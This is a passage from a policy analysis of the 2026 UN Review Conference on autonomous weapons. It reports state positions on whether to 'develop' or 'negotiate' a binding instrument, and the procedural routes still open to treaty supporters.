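### "Develop" instead of "negotiate"

Campaigners wanted the Review Conference to turn the September report into a treaty. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, 66 of them parties to the convention. Türkiye said on the day of the adoption that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument.

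Other governments set out their positions at the preparatory committee in September:

| State | Position on what should happen next |
|---|---|
| Russia | Keep the group as a forum for discussion. Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own methods of human control |
| United States | Several more years of work, perhaps with legal and technical subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about national practice |
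| China | Continue to develop rules, under a mandate that everyone accepts |
| India | More structured deliberation, without stigmatising new technology |
| Switzerland | Negotiate a legally binding instrument, possibly with political commitments alongside it |
| Austria | Negotiate a protocol, because more deliberation won't resolve the remaining disputes |

The American proposal would create some transparency between governments, which could tell one another how they test and review their weapons but wouldn't have to disclose anything. Russia's position conflicts most directly with a common rule on explanations, because a state that chooses its own methods of control would also choose what its operators need to know.

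The Review Conference ran from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS, the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate", so the participants settled on "develop". LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), relaying The Guardian, reports that Russia also dragged out the talks, and that more than 100 states wanted a new treaty.

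The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, so a binding protocol is still possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The result is some progress compared with another mandate to discuss possible elements. But the group still has to agree on the instrument's legal nature and contents, and each decision may affect the other. For example, a government might accept the word "explainable" in guidelines but refuse it in a treaty.

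In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. The ICRC described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. The vote shows that most of the world's governments want negotiations, which a few were able to prevent in Geneva because of the consensus rule there. It doesn't show that all 163 want binding rules, since an instrument can also be a political declaration, and it is even weaker evidence that they want explainable weapons.

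The General Assembly can adopt texts by majority vote, so supporters could try to move the negotiations there. Russia said at the September meeting that using other forums was counterproductive, and India and South Africa, which disagree about how soon to negotiate, warned against parallel processes. A treaty drawn up without the objectors could well include "explainable", perhaps with a definition. But it would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States, which opposed binding rules in November, might not join.
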